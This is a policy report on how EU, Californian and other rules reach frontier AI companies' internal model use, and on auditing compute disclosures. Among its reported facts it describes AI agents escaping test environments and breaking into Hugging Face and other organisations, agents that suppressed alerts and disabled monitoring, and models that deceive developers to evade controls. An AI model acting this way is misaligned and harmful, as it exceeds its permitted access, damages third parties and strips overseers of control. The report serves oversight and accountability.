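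Pistillo's preferred argument relies on another sentence in recital 97, which says that when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Almost any useful internal model would meet this test, because it needs tools and access to computers before it can do much. But the exclusion for purely internal processes, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, applies "in any case", so it seems to override the sentence about systems. If it does, the research model is outside the Act again, and the argument ends up close to the Commission's position.

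The widest reading relies on other EU laws and guidance that count using goods in one's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo admits that this reading would erase most of the difference between placing a model on the market and putting a system into service. It would also mean that the recital's exclusion applied to almost nothing.

The coding model is probably covered and the research model probably is not. The research model could become covered if the company used it to screen job applicants in Europe, or if the model broke into a European company's computers and copied personal data, because both would plausibly affect people's rights. In the second case, the Commission would not find out that the model was covered until after the harm.

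However, if the company made the research model by training a released model further, the Commission would treat the two as one model, so the provider's duty to manage systemic risk would extend to the in-house version.

Whether the rules cover the hypothetical employees who secretly run thousands of copies of a model may therefore depend on whether the company has released that model. If it has, the company's risk duties cover the secret use in principle. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must also describe in a "Model Report" how they have used the model, including to develop other models. If the model is unreleased, there may be no duty at all. In either case, whoever writes the company's report would not know about the secret project and so could not describe it.

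### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Its powers, from mildest to most severe, are:

1. **Requests for information (Article 91).** Officials can demand documents and any other information they need to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55, which contain the documentation and systemic-risk duties. Each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
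2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can do so before release.
3. **Orders (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
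4. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $10,000 under the US survey power.

According to Mondaq, the same maximum penalty applies to a company that ignores a request, obstructs an evaluation, or gives false, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that hides a breach therefore risks a second violation with the same maximum penalty. Penalizing incomplete answers is especially useful for internal workloads, because a company is more likely to leave something out than to invent a figure.

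The most drastic orders, such as withdrawing a model from the market, are the least useful against an internal model. Withdrawal has no obvious effect on a model that was never for sale, and it would not stop staff in California from using it. The Commission could order the company to reduce the risk, but it would first have to establish that the Act covers the model.

Mondaq reports that officials can also inspect premises and interview people when they investigate AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, which include systems a company builds on its own model. An in-house agent platform appears to fit that description if staff in the EU use it. Officials could then ask the people running the agents what the agents do, but inspecting an office in Dublin might not tell them much about a data centre in Indiana.

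A company's answers stay confidential, and Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes procedural rules for investigations that the Commission proposed in October 2026. Under these rules, companies could see the case file only through outside advisers, which would limit what one developer could learn about another.

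The draft would also let any of six investigative steps restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a total of ten years. The extra time would matter for internal use, which might not come to light for several years.

The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, and can send them follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a model have a separate complaints channel, but an internal model has no such customers, so complaints about it are most likely to come from an employee.

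### What the Commission has done with them

The AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, or on August 29, according to Mondaq. The title is slightly confusing because a company can legally ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, whereas Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as binding.

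The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports.

By then officials were concerned about a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models broke into three organisations during security tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

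The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions in early November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen told reporters that officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

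If she is right about that, larger fines for withholding records will not solve the whole problem, because a company cannot hand over records it never kept.

The replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Citing Bloomberg, it reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* draws on the same Bloomberg report. It quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone over the incidents.

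An investigation would be the first real test of whether the Act covers internal work, because the agents escaped during the companies' own testing. The companies could rely on the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is fairly strong for a model that was already on the market or on its way there, but would be much weaker for one the company never meant to release.

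None of the reported questions is about how much compute the companies use internally. However, the AI Office did include the automation of AI research in an overview of recent developments it gave the Act's Advisory Forum on November 16, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### How companies behaved before enforcement began

For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. One was to publish a summary of their training data. Anyone can check whether a company has done so, which makes it possible to see how providers responded.

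*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study that graded five published training data summaries, using a framework built from standards for quality management in software. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

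The researchers found that the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had published no summaries by March 2026, seven months after the duty began. Some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, but the researchers considered this far short of the requirement.

Five summaries are too few to support firm conclusions about quality, and Mozilla, which supported the study, campaigns for openness. The absence of summaries from the largest companies is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's grading. The later deadline for older models does not excuse the missing summaries for newer ones. Cost is not a convincing excuse either, because small research teams produced summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. This seems likely, although the companies also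 had commercial and copyright reasons to keep their data secret.

It is not clear whether OpenAI, Google and xAI have published proper summaries since then. Some companies still lacked them in late August, when the AI Office wrote to more than 30 that had no detailed summary and had not joined its informal talks on compliance. That count excludes any companies that joined the talks but still had no summary, so the total may have been higher.

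A missing summary is also among the easiest violations to detect, whereas no outsider would notice if a company omitted an internal model from its notices to the Commission. The record on summaries suggests that some large developers would delay reporting internal use until officials could penalise them, and that officials would need another way to learn that a report was missing.

### Whether a developer outside the EU could stay out of reach

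A company based outside the EU that places a model on the EU market has the same duties as a European one and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The large American developers all sell there, so the Commission can fine them a share of their worldwide turnover for violations involving the models they release.

This does not automatically give it power over everything else they run. A company could probably keep an internal model beyond the Act if:

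- it trained the model in a separate pre-training run from any model it sells in the EU;
- no staff in the EU use the model or its output;
- the model's work is not essential to a product or service;
- its use does not affect the rights of people in the EU.

The condition about staff is easy to break by accident. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs a research system abroad and shares the results with colleagues in Europe, which could bring the system within the Act. A company could avoid this by allowing access only from its American offices. The Commission already accepts a similar restriction for models that a developer supplies to others outside the EU. If the developer clearly rules out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead.

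The condition about essential work is harder for a frontier developer to meet, because it tends to end up using its best models in work on its products. Officials could learn of an internal model from a public model's file if the internal model had generated training data for the public one. They could also ask a Code signatory which other AI models it plans to use over the next six months to develop a released model, since the Model Report covers this.

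Politics may also limit how far the Commission pushes. President Trump regularly accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and an inquiry into a model that no European has used would be easy to criticize on those grounds.

Whether Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" falls outside the Act depends on how the company trained it, who uses it and for what. The Commission could ask Anthropic about this, but if the company answered that the Act did not apply, officials would need evidence from someone else to show otherwise, most likely an employee.

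## State laws that require reports on internal use

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, explicitly covers internal use. The largest developers must regularly send a state office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in their own use of their models, including models they never release. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

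### Which companies SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same compute threshold as the 2023 executive order. It defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training one. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, whereas BIS left open whether they would.

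Many models that could do serious work in-house fall below the compute threshold. These include the two hypothetical models in the previous section, at 5 × 10^25 operations each, and many distilled models.

Only a "large" frontier developer has to file summaries on internal use. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no product could therefore train a model above the threshold and use it in-house without having to file a summary. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

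Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a poor way to identify such companies, because a company can do a great deal of internal work before it sells anything. The framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover a company with no sales if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

### What companies have to write

SB 53 requires four kinds of document:

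| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | When | What it covers on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed at least yearly | How the company assesses and manages the risks |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | When a model is released | Nothing specific |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | The company's assessments of catastrophic risk |
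| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Whether internal use was involved |

The framework is potentially the strictest of these, because a large developer must follow what it publishes. The developer has to explain how it reviews a model before using it "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders. The law does not define "extensively". A developer that defined the word by the number of copies running or the chip-hours they used would have to measure those things to comply with its own framework, but it could also choose a vaguer definition that required no measurement.

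### The internal-use summary

One sentence of the law requires the company to send summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its frontier models. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which handles the state's response to disasters.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

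- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law does not require a company to report any figures on compute or workloads, such as how many operations or chip-hours it uses internally or how many copies of a model it runs. Nor does the company have to report who uses those copies or what for, or notify the state that it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. Anthropic could go from 30,000 agents to 300,000 between two summaries without mentioning it, unless the number affected its own assessment of the risk.

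The word "any" also leaves some doubt about whether a company must do an assessment at all. The 2023 order's requirement on test results has the same weakness. SB 53 partly fixes this by requiring each large developer's framework to describe how it assesses internal use, so a company that promised an assessment and skipped it would violate its own framework.

The definition of catastrophic risk is a poor fit for the case of the employees who secretly put thousands of copies of a model to work. The risk would clearly count if they were using the copies to build a biological weapon. It probably would not count if they were building a better model, or planning a cyberattack that they supervised closely, because the copies would be under their users' control. The state could still argue that the copies were evading the developer's control.

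### Who sees the summaries and who can check them

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators originally planned to make the risk assessments for internal models public. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the amendments that switched to confidential summaries also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

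Starting in January 2027, OES must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with companies' identities removed. The law doesn't require a report on the internal-use summaries, so outsiders may never learn how many OES received or whether anyone acted on them.

OES also has few ways to check what it receives. SB 53 gives it no power to ask follow-up questions, inspect a company's records or test a model. BIS's proposed rule would have allowed repeated questions, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that left out an important use of a model might mislead officials, but they would need evidence from another source to discover the omission.

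Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on compute every 13 minutes. A court could impose a larger total for several violations, but the amount is still small compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

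A "critical safety incident" can be any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

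If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Employees could fill some of the gaps in these reports. SB 53 bars a company from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who noticed a few thousand unexplained copies of a model might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and removed protection for contractors.

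Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update each person who makes a report every month and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in them. This quarterly sharing is the only part of SB 53 that specifically requires information to reach the board.

### The first year

California said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Legislators had amended SB 53 to limit some categories of incident to those that actually caused harm, which helps explain the state's position. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold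 so that the law covers similar hacks.

OpenAI, which had opposed earlier legislation, also asked for changes. In August it called for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his complaint states that the company told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure counts the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the figure may have come from his investigation rather than from routine reporting.

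The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation, court orders to change OpenAI's practices, and any profits from those practices. The orders could matter far more to OpenAI than SB 53's fines. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

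One allegation directly concerns internal use. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the one category of critical safety incident that does not require harm to anyone. SB 53's reporting requirement would depend on whether the agents had used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge both.

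*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study published in November by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In its account, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. This description is generous, because OES can do little to verify a summary under the current law.

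Ziosi and her co-authors think California needs to go further. They recommend better evaluation and assessment of models, enough reporting on serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. In their view, the state also still has to decide basic matters, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Since doing the work, one co-author has moved to OES and another to Anthropic, so the group is unusually close to the people it writes about.

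### What California may add

In September, Newsom ordered a review, asking experts how California could have independent organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). He had just signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set standards for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

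The experts' recommendations, released on November 18, would require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state itself might also assign evaluations to auditors. A METR employee had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers they depend on for work.

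Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a quarterly report on how each company divides its computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The report would supply much of what the internal-use summary leaves out. California could then cap the share going to automated AI research if it judged the risk unacceptable. A cap would give companies a strong reason to relabel that research as other work, and Wiblin, who supports the plan, warns that the law would have to define AI research in a way that prevents this.

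None of this is law yet. Legislators return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. Becerra welcomed the report and praised several of its proposals, but the cap was not one of them. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. With a two-thirds majority in both houses, legislators could make it effective on the day the governor signs it. A bill passed in a special session would need only simple majorities, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

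### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, it is built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Illinois has stronger checks than California because SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's account of its safety practices with its internal records, which California's OES has no power to do. The audit would expose unreported workloads only if it included records of how the company used its chips.

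### Whether states should do this at all

Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that they worried differing state rules would make American companies less competitive. California Attorney General Bonta opposed the ban, arguing that AI was changing quickly and states could respond more flexibly, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The proposal failed in July 2025, before SB 53 became law.

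President Trump then signed an executive order in December that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. In March 2026, the White House proposed a single national standard to Congress, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. This was apparently the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) attributes to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

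State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. But he thought his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The two sides disagree less about having one national rule than about whether states should act before one exists.

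The complaint about conflicting rules is fairly weak while the states copy one another, because a company could assess its internal use once and adapt the summary for each state. The complaint would be stronger if three states required compute reports but defined AI research differently, because the company would then have to classify the same chip-hours in three ways. Reporting to states also creates a security risk, since every state office that holds descriptions of unreleased models is another target for spies.

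Under SB 53, OES can let companies meet federal incident-reporting standards instead of the state's, provided the federal ones are at least as strict. The law has no such option for the internal-use summary. If Congress overrode the state law without creating its own reporting requirement, those summaries would stop.

A weak national standard could also prevent states from correcting its mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that transparency alone was not enough. If Congress had adopted SB 53 nationally that year and barred states from adding to it, California could not be considering compute reports now. The American Enterprise Institute also sees transparency as only a starting point, but supports beginning there because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

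Wiblin thinks Congress is now unlikely to override California, given how unpopular AI has become with voters, and sees a greater threat in the courts. Developers could argue that compulsory reports violate their right to free speech, or that California is regulating activity outside its borders. The free speech argument should be weaker against a confidential report to a state office than against a statement the company must publish. The argument about borders is more serious for internal use, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location, and a company could train a model in Texas and allow only its staff there to use it.

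## Published breakdowns of company compute and how auditors would check them

Anthropic published a partial compute breakdown in September 2026, two months before California's experts recommended that the state require one. It covered a single week and mainly showed how much research compute went to safety. A full compute allocation disclosure would also give the shares for serving customers and other uses. The research group AI Futures Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) have since proposed regular reports that outsiders could check.

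### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic found that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The safety share was about 12% for "AI-driven" R&D, which AI carries out itself. Soni, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) give the same account.

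Other outlets read the figures differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6% to 12% of the company's compute went toward safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety.

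Mint's version is probably right. Three other outlets support it, and it explains why Ghaffary's range depends on the type of research. Anthropic probably did not count monitoring, because IT之家 reports that it left out the compute used by its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse.

The disagreement changes the estimate of how much compute AI-driven research used. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute that week. If Mint is right, 12% of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety, and the share of R&D compute that AI-driven research used is unknown. That share could be at most half, because safety work made up 6% of all R&D compute, and 12% of any share above half would exceed that.

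The accounts also differ slightly on how Anthropic sorted the jobs. Soni reports that work advancing safety and capability equally counted as capability work. IT之家 describes a broader rule, under which no work that advanced both counted as safety. Anthropic calls its figures conservative because of how it classified this work. It also points out that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model. This makes the 6% a poor measure of the company's effort on safety.

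A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose 10% of research chip-hours normally go to safety. If a big training run doubles research compute for a week while safety work stays the same, the safety share drops to 5%. Shares also don't show how much compute was used in total. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, so its safety share could halve over a year while the compute used for safety doubled. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which would help readers identify unusual weeks but wouldn't give them the totals.

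No outsider is known to have checked the figures. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics like these. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's analysis that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This analysis does not confirm how the company divided its compute.

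Anthropic used Claude to produce another figure in the same post, the share of R&D work that Claude "leads". It sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI did them, and had a separate Claude evaluator rate how automated they were. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. An auditor would face the same risk when checking any compute report that used a model to classify jobs.

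### From job logs to published shares

The AI Futures Project's proposal of November 2026 calls for much more detail. As Dean and Larsen describe it, the process has five steps:

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also list their code and datasets, and inference jobs list the model and the number of tokens.
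2. The company converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100.
3. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It adds the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
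5. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Converting chip-hours to a common unit can change the result a lot. Suppose a company spends 1,000 chip-hours on safety research using H100s, and 1,000 on capabilities research using newer chips that each do the work of four H100s. Safety's share is half in raw chip-hours but only a fifth in H100-equivalent hours. The conversion ratio may also vary with the kind of job, so a company could honestly defend more than one figure for safety's share.

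In full, the hypothetical breakdown that Dean and Larsen use as an illustration is:

| Use of compute | Share in the invented example |
|---|---|
| R&D that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that also feeds into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other R&D" is safety research, it takes 4% of the company's total compute but 6% of its R&D compute (4 ÷ 68). Adding the misuse classifiers brings safety to 8% of the total. The company could truthfully publish any of these three figures as its "safety share", so a reporting rule has to specify both what counts as safety and what the total includes.

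The example has no separate line for internal inference, such as coding agents working for staff. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference between capabilities and safety, so most of it would presumably fall in the 64%. The company's log would already identify these jobs, so the company could publish their share by adding one line. That line would be more useful than most of the others to anyone asking about internal workloads.

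Even an audited breakdown would not reveal a small secret project. If three employees ran 1,000 copies of a model on 1,000 chips at a company with 400,000 chips, they would use 0.25% of its compute, which is lost when the company rounds to whole percentages. The company's job log is more promising, because every job in it needs an owner, and someone inside the company could ask the owner what the job was for.

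### Checking the work an auditor can see

An audit has to test both of Lifland's conditions: that the company used its visible compute as it claims, and that it has no other compute.

For the compute in view, an auditor can compare the job log with the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, then examine a sample of jobs closely. Dean and Larsen's 30 random projects are a sample of this kind, with large projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of the compute labelled as non-capabilities work was really capabilities work, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled project would be about:

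1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If only 2% was mislabelled, the chance falls to about 45%. The auditor also has to recognise the mislabelled project, which is hard from a short description written by the company and much easier for someone who can read the code and question the researchers.

Technical tools could reduce the need to trust the company. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, which appears feasible with current methods. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that a job logged under one model was not running another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes special verification hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides trust, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them. It says this is possible within a few years if governments make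 a serious effort.

Sources differ on how close these tools are to being usable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or in the near future. In the review *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, considers the technical tools unready for use today.

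David writes about treaties between rival countries, which would have strong reasons to cheat and to keep each other's inspectors away from their models. But a government auditing a company on its own territory can enter the building, interview employees and punish false answers, if the law allows it. Company audits therefore don't have to wait for the hardware.

### Finding compute outside the auditor's view

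An auditor can read a company's entire job log and still miss a data centre that the company left out. Watching data centres from outside only helps to count them. As the New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says, a data centre training a new model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes.

The auditor's basic check is a balance:

chips × hours = chip-hours logged + chip-hours idle + chip-hours unexplained

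Suppose a company shows its auditor complete records for 400,000 H100s over 30 days, during which the chips were idle 7% of the time. The company has another 120,000 H100s that it does not mention.

| Millions of chip-hours | With the company's own chip count | With an independent chip count |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 288.0 | 374.4 |
| Logged jobs | 267.8 | 267.8 |
| Idle | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 86.4 |

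The company's records balance because it left the extra chips out of both the count and the log. The auditor can find the gap only with a chip count from a source outside the company. At 25% of peak speed, the unexplained chip-hours amount to about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples almost thirteen times. If the company had reported that 64% of its compute went to capabilities research and had used all the hidden chips for the same purpose, the true share would be 72%.

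The cluster reports required by the 2023 executive order would have supplied much of the independent chip count, since a datacenter with 120,000 H100s was above the reporting threshold. But companies did not have to name a cluster's tenant, and a cluster of 90,000 H100s would have been below the threshold.

Without official reports, an auditor could start from outside estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use, including rented capacity. An auditor could use these estimates to detect a very large omission, but they are probably too rough to detect the one in the example, where the company has 30% more chips than it declared. Epoch put OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10% to 15%, and the top of that range is 50% higher than the bottom.

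The hidden chips also might not belong to an AI developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An auditor would need to visit a developer's own sites and also ask cloud companies what the developer had rented from them. Embedded evaluators would not be enough on their own, because they would see roughly what an internal risk team sees, and that team may not know about every contract.

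### ARI's confidential quarterly reports

ARI wants companies to report to the federal government and would keep most of the information confidential. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the plan in October, when Jay Clayton's task force was still working out how the government should deal with developers.

The plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would apply to a company that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Unlike SB 53, the plan has no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up without sales would have to report.

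Each company would file a report every quarter on how far AI had automated its R&D. The report would have to include:

- the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories of R&D activity;
- the share of the AI's autonomous output that a human had examined;
- whether supervisors had enough time and information to assess the AI's work, and could intervene before anyone used it.

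Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many researcher hours the AI's work was equivalent to, but only as a supplement. If automation changed materially between quarterly reports, the company would have to report the change within four business days of discovering it. ARI borrowed this timetable from the rules for publicly traded companies.

The word "autonomous" will need a careful definition. In Anthropic's figures for August 2026, none of its measured R&D work was fully autonomous, but Claude led 26% of it under human supervision. If "autonomous" meant without any human involvement, a company with 30,000 agents doing research and engineering could have reported zero. "Material" will also need a definition. The share of work that Claude led had been below 1% in February, so quarterly reports would have captured some of the increase, but it is unclear which change would have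 been material enough to trigger a four-day notice. ARI would leave the measurement rules to the regulator.

The filings cover the automation of AI research, so they would also miss a group of employees using copies of a model to plan a cyberattack. ARI does not include a hardware inventory in the filings, so the regulator would have the same balancing problem as the auditor in the example.

ARI is stronger on enforcement. Companies would have to keep internal records, which the regulator or an accredited verifier could examine. They would face penalties for failing to keep these records or for knowingly making false statements. These requirements would help with a problem European officials ran into, which was that companies apparently did not always know what their own agents had been doing. A company that corrected an honest mistake would be protected, and a truthful report could never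 be the sole reason for a penalty, so companies would have less reason to hide bad news.

Support for this kind of reporting extends beyond people who want to slow AI down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but they want the government and the public to see more of how companies automate AI research.

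### Secrets, costs and disputed categories

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because a complete job log would show a competitor which experiments they were running, with which data and at what scale. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes a similar dilemma for AI evaluations. Developers may have to give an outside auditor their models, which are their most valuable property, because an evaluation without that access may be ineffective. A compute audit is somewhat easier, because an auditor can check how long a job ran, and on which chips, without a copy of the model.

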